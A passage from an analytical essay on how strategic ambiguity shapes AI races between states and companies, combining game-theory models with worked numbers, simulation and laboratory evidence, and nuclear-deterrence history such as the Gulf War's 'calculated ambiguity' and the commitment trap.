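| | Gain 1, loss 8 (complements) | Gain 8, loss 1 (substitutes) |
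| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning on the midpoint, 40% | Builds if cost is below 3.8 | Builds if cost is below 5.2 |
| Planning on the worst case, 60% | Builds if cost is below 5.2 | Builds if cost is below 3.8 |

In both columns, the worst case is a rival who is likely to build. That prospect makes the leader in the first column more inclined to build and the leader in the second less. So vagueness provokes an ambiguity-averse rival that mainly fears falling behind, and restrains one that is mainly tempted by the chance to get ahead.

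A government that keeps its weapons secret may not know which kind of rival it faces. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with a simplified version of their model of weapons inspections. Suppose a greedy big power would attack a small one if it put the chance that the small one was armed below 30%, while a fearful big power would attack if it put the chance above 50%. The small power can run a weapons programme with a 40% chance of success, refuse to show the result, and be safe from both. If inspectors revealed the result, a greedy power would attack if the programme had failed, and a fearful one would attack if it had succeeded.

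But suppose the greedy power is deterred only by at least a 50% chance of weapons, while any chance above 30% alarms the fearful one. Then no level of doubt can deter the first without alarming the second. The case for vagueness depends on the fearful rival being fairly hard to alarm. People who expect AI to give its owner a decisive advantage have reason to doubt that such a rival exists, because they think falling behind would be a disaster.

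### What AI developers keep to themselves

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how dangerous an AI race would be, but several of them agree that rivals can't easily see one another's progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, points out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, because the important advances are in data, private code and private computing clusters.

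Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks companies and countries can make informed estimates of how much computing power their rivals have. But one country may secretly control a data centre in another, and it is hard to check what the machines in any data centre are doing. Developers can also get more out of the same machines by using better training methods, which are easier to hide than data centres.

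AI companies used to publish more about their models. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld how much computing power it had used in training, and gave competition as one of its reasons. A company may also use a new model internally before announcing it, so its released products show only the least that it can do. A cautious rival will assume that the company has a better model than those it has released.

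Companies have been more open about when they would slow down, but those conditions depend on things that outsiders can't observe. Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did so. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had gone further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

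Promises like these turn safety measures into strategic complements. If each company's restraint depends on what the others are doing, a company that can't see the others' safety measures may assume they have relaxed theirs and relax its own. Even with a written policy, a competitor that wants to know whether Anthropic would pause has to guess how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar case, in which the United States would rather nobody built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every task. It believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards losing control and being at China's mercy as equally bad, so it builds.

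Suppose instead that the United States thinks the chance of China building one is between 4% and 14%. At the midpoint of 9% it would hold back, but under the maxmin rule it plans on 14% and builds. China could change that decision by being more open, if what it revealed was reassuring. But the United States may also be unsure of its own ability to keep control. If it puts the chance of failure between 5% and 25%, it plans on 25% and holds back. Ambiguity about a rival therefore encourages racing, but an AI race also involves ambiguity about the technology, which discourages it.

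Disclosure can also alarm rivals. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on the market. It surprised officials in Washington, many of whom had thought Chinese companies were further behind, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Their first response was to want to compete harder, as the spiral argument would predict, but they were reacting to a disclosure that left no doubt that DeepSeek was strong. The company had published R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) along with a paper on how it was trained.

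### An AI race as a game

There has been no full-scale race to AGI to study, but people have simulated one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually took part, two playing governments (the United States and China) and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

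Each turn stood for about two years. Each team divided its research effort among projects and chose up to two other actions without knowing the other teams' choices. Teams could keep their choices secret even after the turn ended. A facilitator then decided what happened. If a team reached the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll, weighted by how much safety research had been done, usually determined whether the world survived.

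Secrecy shaped much of what happened. The facilitators list research theft among the most common events in the game, and players who hadn't protected their work often learned of the theft only near the end. A company might sign a treaty not to advance the frontier and then continue in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, someone often broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

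The facilitators also noticed that a military build-up seemed to cause less instability than a build-up of cyber weapons. They suggested that this might be because governments build up armies in public but can build up cyber weapons in private. This is the closest of their observations to a comparison between open and hidden strength, and it favours the spiral argument.

Other observations count against this argument. When all the research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Teams that attacked the leader had sometimes learned about its project from published research. No team chose to delay the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators gave almost all of them the option. Rivals raced whether their information was good or bad, so removing secrecy might change how a race ends without preventing it.

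Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not set out to test any of this. They didn't run some games with secret moves and others without, so their results can't show what difference secrecy made. The evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders was a guess. The rules also encouraged secrecy, since players who are offered secret moves will naturally try them. The games are useful for showing how a race could go wrong, but not for estimating how likely that is.

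### Whether a faster race would be a clearer one

If vagueness is the danger, slowing AI development might prolong it. Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or where those rivals would draw a red line. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still learning how each other would behave and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A longer period gives governments more chances to misjudge a rival, so reaching AGI faster could be safer.

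She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might view a blockade or sanctions. If rivals had similar forecasts of a move's consequences, they would be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted.

Her argument depends on others being able to see the progress. She assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs, even if the details stay private. She accepts that a patchwork of secret, near-AGI systems would make suspicion worse. She therefore favours speed combined with openness, and a fast, secret race would have the faults she worries about.

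Faster development lowers the overall chance of a crisis only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If the unclear period lasts 20 years and carries a 3% chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance of at least one crisis is about 46%. If faster development cuts the period to 10 years and the yearly risk stays at 3%, the chance falls to 26%. But if the rush also doubles the yearly risk to 6%, the chance is again about 46%.

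Brundage gives reasons to think the yearly risk would rise. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety, and he already sees signs of this. They now allow only days or weeks for outside testing before a release, while some used to hold models back for many months. He grants that better testing may explain part of the change. He also thinks the balance between rivals could shift within weeks or months, leaving leaders little time to learn how to avoid a war, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States had years.

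The two also disagree about how long the unclear period will last. Writing in 2025, Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, little of that period is left to shorten, and going faster would add risk for very little extra clarity.

Katzke and Futerman, writing before Kreps, had a more basic objection to racing. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, but that would also give rivals a strong reason to use force to stop that state from finishing. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The state might hide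 the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or the rival might think it could win, which requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

They conclude that racing is self-defeating and that each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Baliga and Sjöström analysed this kind of game, in which the main problem is a lack of trust. The argument answers people who want to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. It is a weaker reply to Kreps, who wants AGI to be shared infrastructure and does not want a secret project. But her proposal requires rivals to speed up and show each other more at the same time, and she admits that a state that does so while its rival hides may be left at a disadvantage. The same fear of being the only one to hold back drives the spiral.

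## Why it matters whether capabilities, intentions or red lines are vague

Vagueness can deter a cautious rival or push the same rival to race, depending on what the rival is unsure about. More doubt about how likely a stronger state is to dominate it makes racing look safer, while more doubt about how likely it is to suffer for trying to catch up makes racing look more dangerous.

### One rival with two doubts

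A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose one state, the leader, is ahead in AI, and a rival is deciding whether to race or hold back. Let q be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage and exploits it. Let r be the chance that the leader punishes the rival for racing, for example with sanctions or sabotage. The rival's payoffs are:

- Holding back: 60(1 − q)
- Racing: 35 − 15q − 40r

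A rival that holds back gets 60 if the leader never dominates it, because it has saved money, taken more care over safety and kept a settlement possible. If the leader does dominate it, it gets nothing. A rival that races gets only 35 even if things go well, but it keeps 20 if the leader pulls ahead, since it has some strength of its own. Punishment costs it 40 in either case. (Racing might also make domination less likely. The 20 can be read as an average that already allows for this.)

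If the rival knows that q is 0.4 and r is 0.1, holding back is worth 36 and racing is worth 25, so it holds back.

Now suppose the leader stops revealing what its AI can do, and the rival knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.7. Under the maxmin rule, the rival values each option at the worst q in that range, which is 0.7 for both. Holding back is now worth 18 and racing 20.5, so the rival races, even though the middle of the range is still 0.4 and the leader may be no stronger than before.

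If the leader also becomes vague about how it would respond, so that r could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the value of racing falls to 16.5 and the rival holds back again. But if the top of the range for q then rises to 0.8, holding back is worth 12 and racing is worth 15, so the rival races despite the vague threat.

| | r known to be 0.1 | r between 0 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q known to be 0.4 | Holds back (36 against 25) | Holds back (36 against 21) |
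| q between 0.1 and 0.7 | Races (18 against 20.5) | Holds back (18 against 16.5) |
| q between 0.1 and 0.8 | Races (12 against 19) | Races (12 against 15) |

In each cell, the first number is the value of holding back. Restraint becomes more attractive relative to racing as you move right in the table, and less attractive as you move down. The rival has the strongest reason to hold back in the top right cell, where it knows how likely the leader is to dominate it but not how likely punishment is. A leader that wants the rival to hold back should therefore be clear about its power and plans, and if it is vague about anything, that should be only its response.

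A leader that is vague about everything may get either result. To keep the rival's choice the same, vagueness has to add about 1.1 percentage points to the top of the range for r for every point it adds to the top of the range for q.

It can also be hard to be vague about only one of these. If a company won't say how well its unreleased model breaks into other people's software, foreign governments are left unsure whether the company's country could come to dominate them and how much damage it could do if they tried to catch up. The secrecy then raises their worst-case estimates of both risks.

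### Ruling out the frightening end

Because the worst q for both options is the highest one, a maxmin rival in this model pays no attention to the rest of the range. Write Q for the highest q it thinks possible and R for the highest r. It holds back if 60 − 60Q is more than 35 − 15Q − 40R, which means that

Q < (25 + 40R) / 45.

If the rival knows that r is 0.1, it races once Q exceeds about 0.64. If r could be as high as 0.2, that limit rises to about 0.73. With no chance of punishment, the limit is about 0.56.

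The amount of ambiguity is therefore a poor guide to what the rival will do. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, define two ranges as equally ambiguous if one is the other shifted up or down. In their example, an urn holds 100 balls, each white or black. Knowing that at least 20 are white and at least 40 are black is as ambiguous as knowing that at least 10 are white and at least 50 are black, because either way the colour of 40 balls is unknown. On this definition, a q between 0 and 0.6 is as ambiguous as one between 0.1 and 0.7, but with r at 0.1 the rival holds back in the first case (24 against 22) and races in the second. A rival that is sure q lies between 0.65 and 0.7 faces very little ambiguity, and it also races.

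So a leader that wants restraint has to rule out the outcomes its rival fears most, though it doesn't have to remove all doubt. Publishing records that raise the bottom of the range from 0.1 to 0.5 would make the rival much better informed without changing its choice. Verification would help only if it lowered the top of the range.

The leader can do this by reassuring its rival about either its capabilities or its intentions, because q depends on both. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a 20% to 70% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 50% to 100% chance of exploiting one if it does. Multiplying these gives the range for q used above, 0.1 to 0.7. If the leader could show that its chance of gaining the advantage was at most 60%, Q would fall to 0.6 and the rival would hold back, however much it distrusted the leader's motives. The rival would also hold back if it were sure that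 the chance of exploitation was at most 90%, since Q would then be 0.63.

A maxmin rival is easier to alarm than to reassure. A promise not to exploit an advantage does not reassure it if it can put no limit on the chance that the promise is false. Even if the rival thinks the promise is probably sincere, the top of its range for the probability of exploitation stays at 100%. If the top is below 100%, a hostile remark by one of the leader's generals can raise it at once.

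Vague intentions also matter more in a strong state than in a weak one. If everyone knows the leader has only a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, q can't be above 0.5, so the rival holds back regardless of what it thinks of the leader's intentions. If everyone knows the chance is 90%, the rival holds back only if it is sure that the chance of exploitation is below about 72%. The same vague policy may therefore do little harm while a state is one of several competitors, but cause alarm once it is far ahead.

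### When different payoffs change the result

The maxmin rival prefers racing only because it makes the worst case less bad. The table shows how the result changes with the amount a racing rival keeps if the leader dominates it. The other payoffs are unchanged and r is known to be 0.1.

| Payoff from racing if the leader dominates | Rival races if the top of the range for q is above |
| --- | --- |
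| 30 | 53% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 4 or less | Never races |

A government has a strong reason to race in AI if it thinks coming second would still let it defend itself, but no reason if it thinks second place would be worthless and doesn't expect to come first. Believing that the winner will take everything therefore leads states to race only if they think they might win, or at least stop someone else from winning.

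An ambiguity-averse rival judges a threatened punishment by multiplying the loss by the highest probability it can't rule out. A chance of up to 20% of losing 40 deters it exactly as much as a known 10% chance of losing 80, so a leader could replace a vague threat with a clear threat of something worse. The leader may still prefer the vague threat because it has the effect of a 20% threat without having to be carried out that often, much as insurers could check fewer claims by not announcing how often they check.

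Vagueness deters a rival only if it makes the rival think a stronger response is possible than it did before. If the rival had expected a 30% chance of punishment, a new policy that left it guessing between 0 and 20% would weaken the threat.

The model also assumes that a rival that holds back won't be punished, which may not be true if the red line is vague. A government that doesn't know which kinds of AI research will provoke sabotage may fear for its ordinary research too. When q is between 0.1 and 0.7 and r is between 0 and 0.2, holding back is worth 18 to the rival and racing is worth 16.5. But if the rival can't rule out a 4% chance that the leader will punish it by mistake even when it holds back, the value of holding back falls to 16.4 and the rival races. A threat of uncertain severity can deter such a rival, but it may fail if the rival doesn't know who will be punished.

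The maxmin rule sometimes gives no answer. Suppose there is no punishment, and the leader's domination would leave the rival with nothing whether it had raced or not. Holding back is then worth 60(1 − q) and racing 35(1 − q), so holding back is better for every q below 1. But if the rival can't rule out that q is 1, both options are worth 0 in the worst case, and the rule can't rank them. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction whatever their own government does, and can't put an upper limit on that chance, is in the same position and needs another rule to decide between racing and holding back.

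### A rival who also hopes for the best

Hartmann and Kelsey use a milder rule, in which a person gives some weight to the worst probability in the range and the rest to the best. In the model, the rival behaves as though q were a weighted average of the two ends of its range. With q between 0.1 and 0.7 and three quarters of the weight on the worst case, that average is 0.55, and the rival holds back. It races only if it puts more than about 91% of the weight on the worst case. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a weight of about 68% is enough to make it race.

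The argument that vagueness about power causes racing is therefore weaker than the first table suggests. It holds only if the rival is extremely cautious or the range is very wide. Ellsberg's rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst case and a best guess, gives a similar result. With a best guess of 0.4 and a worst case of 0.7, the rival races only if the worst case gets more than about 81% of the weight.

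Under the rule Hartmann and Kelsey use, the bottom of the range also matters. Suppose the rival puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case, and a disclosure raises the bottom of its range from 0.1 to 0.5 while the top stays at 0.7. The weighted average rises to 0.65, and the rival switches from holding back to racing. Showing strength can alarm a rival that had hoped its opponent was weaker, as DeepSeek's release of R1 alarmed officials in Washington.

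The rule also weakens the case for vague threats. If r could be anything from 0 to 0.2, a rival that weights the two ends equally treats it as 0.1, so the vague threat deters it no more than a known 10% chance would. A rival that gives more weight to the best case finds the vague threat less frightening than the clear one. German leaders in 1914 seem to have been more like this rival than a maxmin one.

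### Caution and pessimism look alike

In the model, a maxmin rival whose ranges reach 0.7 for q and 0.2 for r makes the same choice as an ordinary pessimist who is certain that q is 0.7 and r is 0.2. So a government that races after its competitor becomes secretive may not be ambiguity-averse. It may just think that a competitor with something to hide is probably strong.

The difference affects how the leader could reassure the rival. A pessimist lowers its estimate whenever it gets good news, so a few modest signs of restraint might lower its q from 0.7 to 0.6 and persuade it to hold back. A maxmin rival needs evidence strong enough to rule out probabilities above 0.64.

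Ellsberg's urns made it easy to tell ambiguity aversion from a single pessimistic estimate because a bet on red and a bet on black have opposite worst cases. A contest over AI seldom offers a choice like that, but a third country might face one. Suppose a small country gets 50 if it sides with the leader and the leader comes to dominate, 50 if it sides with the rival and the leader doesn't, and 20 if it stays neutral. Let q be the probability that the leader comes to dominate. If the country has any single estimate of q, one of the two sides is worth at least 25 on average, so it should choose that side. A maxmin country instead judges each option by its worst case. If it puts q between 0.1 and 0.7, it values the leader's side at 5 and the rival's at 15, so it stays neutral.

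Even neutrality wouldn't prove the country was ambiguity-averse, because it might just dislike gambling, even at known odds. Calford (2017) points out in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory* that dislike of known risks and dislike of unknown odds both make safe options more attractive, and that people with one tend to have the other. Researchers who measure only one may therefore attribute the other's effects to it.

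Calford's own experiment separated them. In its main game, one player could take $18 (Canadian) for certain or choose one of two gambles, each paying $25 or $14 depending on what the other player did. Someone who didn't mind risk or ambiguity would never take the $18, because one of the gambles is worth at least $19.50 on average whatever they expect the other player to do. Someone who considers only the worst case would take the $18, since either gamble might pay just $14.

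The same people also chose between urns much like Ellsberg's, which revealed their attitude to ambiguity, and between safe and risky bets at known odds, which revealed their attitude to risk. Calford found that ambiguity aversion and risk aversion affected how people played the main game by similar amounts. Another group saw their opponents' choices in these tests before playing against them, and adjusted their play more to the opponent's attitude to risk than to the opponent's attitude to ambiguity. A government planning to exploit a rival's ambiguity aversion would have to notice that trait and judge its effect correctly, which this result suggests may be hard.

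### What people do against an opponent they can't predict

Economic theory has a more general version of the claim that caution can lead to either racing or restraint. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, found that ambiguity has opposite effects under strategic complements and substitutes. Their model also covers competition between firms, bargaining and voluntary donations that benefit a whole group. For example, people who aren't sure that others will donate may donate more themselves.

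The direction of each effect depends on people being pessimistic about what others will do. In *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2006), Eichberger and Kelsey also considered people who respond to ambiguity by hoping for the best, and found that an increase in optimism has the opposite effect in both kinds of game. They had in mind people who start businesses or try to become rock musicians, and the founder of an AI company may be similar.

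Kelsey and le Roux (2017), in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, tested the prediction on 181 people in Delhi and Exeter in 2010 and 2011. Each person, as either a row or a column player, chose one of three options in each of four games, two with complements and two with substitutes. Between games, they bet on a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they only partly knew. Dice then selected one game and one bet for payment, with 100 points worth £2 in Exeter.

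One game of each kind gave the row player these points, depending on the column player's choice:

| Game | Row player's option | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | Top | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| | Centre | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| | Bottom | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Substitutes | Top | 0 | 70 | 170 |
| | Centre | 100 | 165 | 165 |
| | Bottom | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Without ambiguity, both games have only one equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Centre and the column player chooses Middle. With enough ambiguity, the theory predicts that the row player will instead choose the row with a fixed payment, which is Top in the first game and Bottom in the second.

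On average, 69% of row players took the fixed payment in the two games with complements, as did 54% in one game with substitutes and 65% in the other. Only 17% of row players chose Centre against local opponents in the complements game shown above.

Their caution cost them money. In that game, Centre earns less than Top on average only if the column player chooses Left more than about 15% of the time. But 93% of column players chose Middle, so Centre would have earned at least 125 points on average, against 115 for Top.

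Kelsey and le Roux concluded that ambiguity had opposite effects under complements and substitutes, as the theory predicts. That conclusion depends on how the theory orders the options in each game, but in all four games most players took the option that paid the same whatever the opponent did. The results fit both the theory and the simpler idea that people prefer a sure payment when they can't predict someone else. Kelsey and le Roux argue that ordinary risk aversion is an unlikely explanation because the sums were small, though they also say that future experiments should control for it.

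A state in an AI race has no such option. In the worked model, a rival that holds back is exposed to the leader's power, and one that races is also exposed to punishment. The experiment supports the view that people become cautious when they can't predict an opponent. It provides less evidence about what a cautious person will do when the outcome of every choice depends on the opponent's behaviour.

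### From students to states

People's caution depends a lot on the setting. When the prizes were equal, 73% of Kelsey and le Roux's subjects bet on the balls whose number they knew. When the prize for those balls fell from 100 points to 95, 74% bet on the other balls. Yet many of the same people gave up more than 5 points to avoid relying on an opponent. Only about 5% avoided ambiguity in every game and every bet.

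Kelsey and le Roux (2014) had earlier found the same gap in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*. They had 80 students play a game in which two players do well only if their choices match, but one of them can take a safe payment instead. Players often took the safe payment even when, under the standard theory, they shouldn't have, and their choices in the game had no significant connection with how they bet on draws from urns. So one can't expect a foreign leader's attitude to ambiguity in one setting, or their general temperament, to predict how they will respond to ambiguity in a crisis.

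Ambiguity also depends on the opponent. In *Granny versus Game Theorist*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006) had people play against a game theorist, other participants, or a grandmother who knew nothing of economic strategy. They inferred that the grandmother created more ambiguity than the game theorist. People may therefore plan less for the worst case against a rival whose reasoning they understand than against an equally strong rival whose reasoning they don't.

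Kelsey and le Roux expected the Exeter students to be more cautious with opponents in India, but found little evidence of it. In both complements games, students who could choose differently against a local and a foreign opponent were less likely to play safe against the foreign one. This may be partly because some students worried, in an overheard conversation, that treating the two differently might look racist. Governments that are suspicious of each other have other reasons for caution, so we can't infer from this result how Washington and Beijing see one another.

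*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,500 people, a representative sample of the Spanish population, played a game where a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A maxmin model predicted that they would contribute more if they didn't know the odds of success or how much effort it would take, but on average they contributed the same amount. The ambiguity in that game was about the task rather than about the other players, which may be why the result differs. An AI race has both kinds, and this experiment tested only the kind that corresponds to uncertainty about the technology.

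Unlike contests between states, these experiments involved small stakes and inexperienced players, and most of the games were played once, without feedback. Governments watch each other for years and can talk, which gives them chances to learn and more chances to deceive.

Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on groups is mixed. In their review of earlier work, Kelsey and le Roux cite an experiment by Keck, Diecidue and Budescu in which people became more neutral towards ambiguity after discussing a choice with others, and groups were more neutral than individuals. In another, by Charness, Karni and Levin, people who didn't mind ambiguity often persuaded others to choose as they did. But Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian found that pairs were still averse to ambiguity, and would pay less for a gamble than the average of what the two people would have paid separately.

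If discussion makes officials more neutral toward ambiguity, a government that puts q between 0.1 and 0.7 might settle on a figure near the middle, and in the worked model it would then hold back. But a defence ministry official, whose career may depend on never underestimating a threat, has reasons to argue for 0.7 that the students in these experiments lacked.

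## What the nuclear record shows

Nuclear history offers a long record of governments guessing about rivals that hid information from them. The record is hard to interpret because a government deterred by a threat looks the same afterwards as one that never meant to act. Historians also know how each case ended, and they tend to retell it with a clear lesson.

### Calculated ambiguity in the Gulf War

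After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition preparing to expel it feared that it would use chemical weapons, as it had against Iran in the 1980s. That December, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones, but he didn't tell the Iraqis. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000) uses memoirs and transcripts to reconstruct what American officials said instead.

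In a letter dated 9 January 1991, Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons. James Baker, the secretary of state, told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that Americans would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it. Baker never said the word "nuclear", but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear. He coined the phrase "calculated ambiguity" for this policy. He did say explicitly that if Iraq used such weapons, the coalition would fight to remove its government as well as to free Kuwait.

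The red line was therefore clear, and only part of the response was vague. Some of the vagueness was unplanned. One Marine general told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse", and later admitted he had made this up.

Iraq didn't use chemical or biological weapons in the war. General Wafic al-Samarrai, who had run Iraqi military intelligence, later said that Saddam's advisers had told him the Americans would certainly respond with nuclear weapons. In 1995, after UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had put biological agents in missile warheads, Aziz and other officials also said that the American warning had stopped Iraq from using these weapons. If these accounts are true, the vague threat worked well, because Iraqi leaders planned for a response that Bush had already ruled out, as the maxmin rule would have led them to do. By al-Samarrai's account,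 though, they thought a nuclear response was certain, which would make them pessimistic rather than unsure of the odds.

Sagan doubts the accounts. In 1995, it suited Iraq to look like a victim of nuclear threats, and it suited Saddam to tell his officers that he had spared the nation a nuclear attack rather than admit that he had feared for his own position. Most importantly, Bush's letter had given the same warning against using chemical or biological weapons, supporting terrorism against the coalition, and destroying Kuwait's oil installations, yet Iraq went on to order terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. Saddam may have thought a nuclear response to burning oil wells much less likely than one to nerve gas, so his defiance doesn't prove that the nuclear hint had no effect. But Baker's clear threat to remove him could also explain his restraint, and the record doesn't show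 which threat mattered.

Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that their nuclear hint had been a bluff. Sagan expects this to push future presidents towards more explicit threats, since a rival who has read the memoirs may assume that another vague threat is also a bluff.

According to Sagan, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, cited the Gulf War as a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against chemical and biological attacks. *Essentials of Post–Cold War Deterrence*, a 1995 paper by the command's advisers, recommended keeping adversaries unsure how the United States would respond to a challenge. The advisers thought that appearing too rational would weaken deterrence, and recommended that the country's image include the possibility that it would become "irrational and vindictive" if someone attacked its vital interests.

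This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but his threat depends on events that really could get out of control, whereas the advisers wanted some officials to appear out of control. Their advice makes the United States vague about its intentions as well as its response. A rival that thinks Washington may be vindictive has less reason to believe that restraint will keep it safe. The paper remained classified for some years, and there is no sign that any government changed its plans because of it, so it is evidence only of what American planners believed.

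### The commitment trap

Sagan thought the vague threats might well deter, but objected that they could do so only by making a president more likely to use nuclear weapons. In his account, deterrence works when the harm from punishment, multiplied by the chance that it will happen, is greater than the gain from aggression. A rival can judge most of what determines that chance before anyone makes a threat, including what the United States has at stake and what it would suffer in return. A threat changes only how much a president's reputation would suffer if he did nothing. If deterrence fails, concern for his reputation may lead him to use nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to. Sagan called this the "commitment trap" and thought it applied to both vague and explicit threats.

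No president has faced exactly this choice, so Sagan's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning was vague, and it came too late, because Soviet leaders had decided on the deployment months earlier. When American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers he wished he had said he didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. He ordered a naval blockade, and his staff also drafted a speech announcing an air attack.

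The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asked why there should be a trap when nobody has promised a nuclear response. He couldn't believe that a president would order one for the sake of reputation. Another critic, Susan Martin, argued that a president loses face by failing to punish an attack, and can avoid this by retaliating with conventional weapons.

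Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, tested the argument on about 1,000 Americans. Participants read about a future president who learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One group read only his announcement of this. A second also read his warning that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" with all military options open, and a third read an explicit nuclear threat. In the scenario, North Korea then killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops on Okinawa, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

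When the response was conventional, people approved of the president about as much after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly less after the explicit threat. After the vague threat, they also preferred a conventional response to a nuclear one. On this evidence, the American public doesn't create the trap that Sagan feared. But Kennedy worried about Soviet opinion as well as voters, and presidents may act on mistaken expectations of how the public will react.

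The finding only partly helps defenders of calculated ambiguity, because a rival who knows that a president can abandon a vague threat without penalty has less reason to believe it. Sagan's trap and the threat's power to deter both depend on that penalty, so evidence against the trap also weakens the case that the threat deters.

US policy has remained vague. War on the Rocks noted that the first Trump administration copied the Obama administration's statement on when it might use nuclear weapons almost word for word. The statement reserved them for "extreme circumstances", and the Trump version added examples of non-nuclear attacks that might qualify. In a later essay, Sagan proposed replacing vague nuclear threats against biological and cyber attacks with defences that would make such attacks fail.

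### Comparing vague and explicit threats

Smetana and colleagues measured how a president's own public reacts to his threats, while Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed people on the receiving end. In 2023 and 2024, they gave two samples of the British public (about 800 and 1,060 people) and 117 members of parliament a story in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the vague version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces and says that Russia's early-warning systems could detect such an attack. In the explicit version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of either.

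| | After the vague threat | After an explicit threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public (first sample): thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line | 35% | 56% |
| Public (first sample): would support crossing the line | 54% | 45% |
| MPs: average estimate of the chance of nuclear use | 34% | About 39% |

Explicit threats were more believable and more effective, although the effect on MPs was modest. In the public samples, they made people less willing to resist now, but also made them see Russia as more dangerous and more supportive of defence spending.

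This doesn't show that vague threats are generally weak, because the vague threat was also milder. It contained no hint of nuclear weapons, while in the explicit version Western intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the American experiment, the president's vague threat used wording close to the Pentagon's real formula, and participants thought nuclear use only slightly less likely than after an explicit threat, a difference that was not statistically significant. A vague threat can therefore be nearly as frightening as a clear one if its wording points to the worst case. Both experiments asked for a single answer about likelihood, so they didn't measure whether vagueness widened the range of probabilities that people thought possible.

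Russia has provided a real test since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. German researchers compiled a 257-page index of nuclear-related statements and the responses to them up to June 2023. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk became more prominent in autumn 2022, when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson, than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. According to press reports that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

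Western governments kept arming Ukraine, but they withheld some weapons for months or years and sent no troops to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz report that most Chinese analysts think Russia's largely vague signals worked. But Western governments had their own reasons to avoid a war with Russia, and nobody knows what they would have sent if Moscow had said nothing.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

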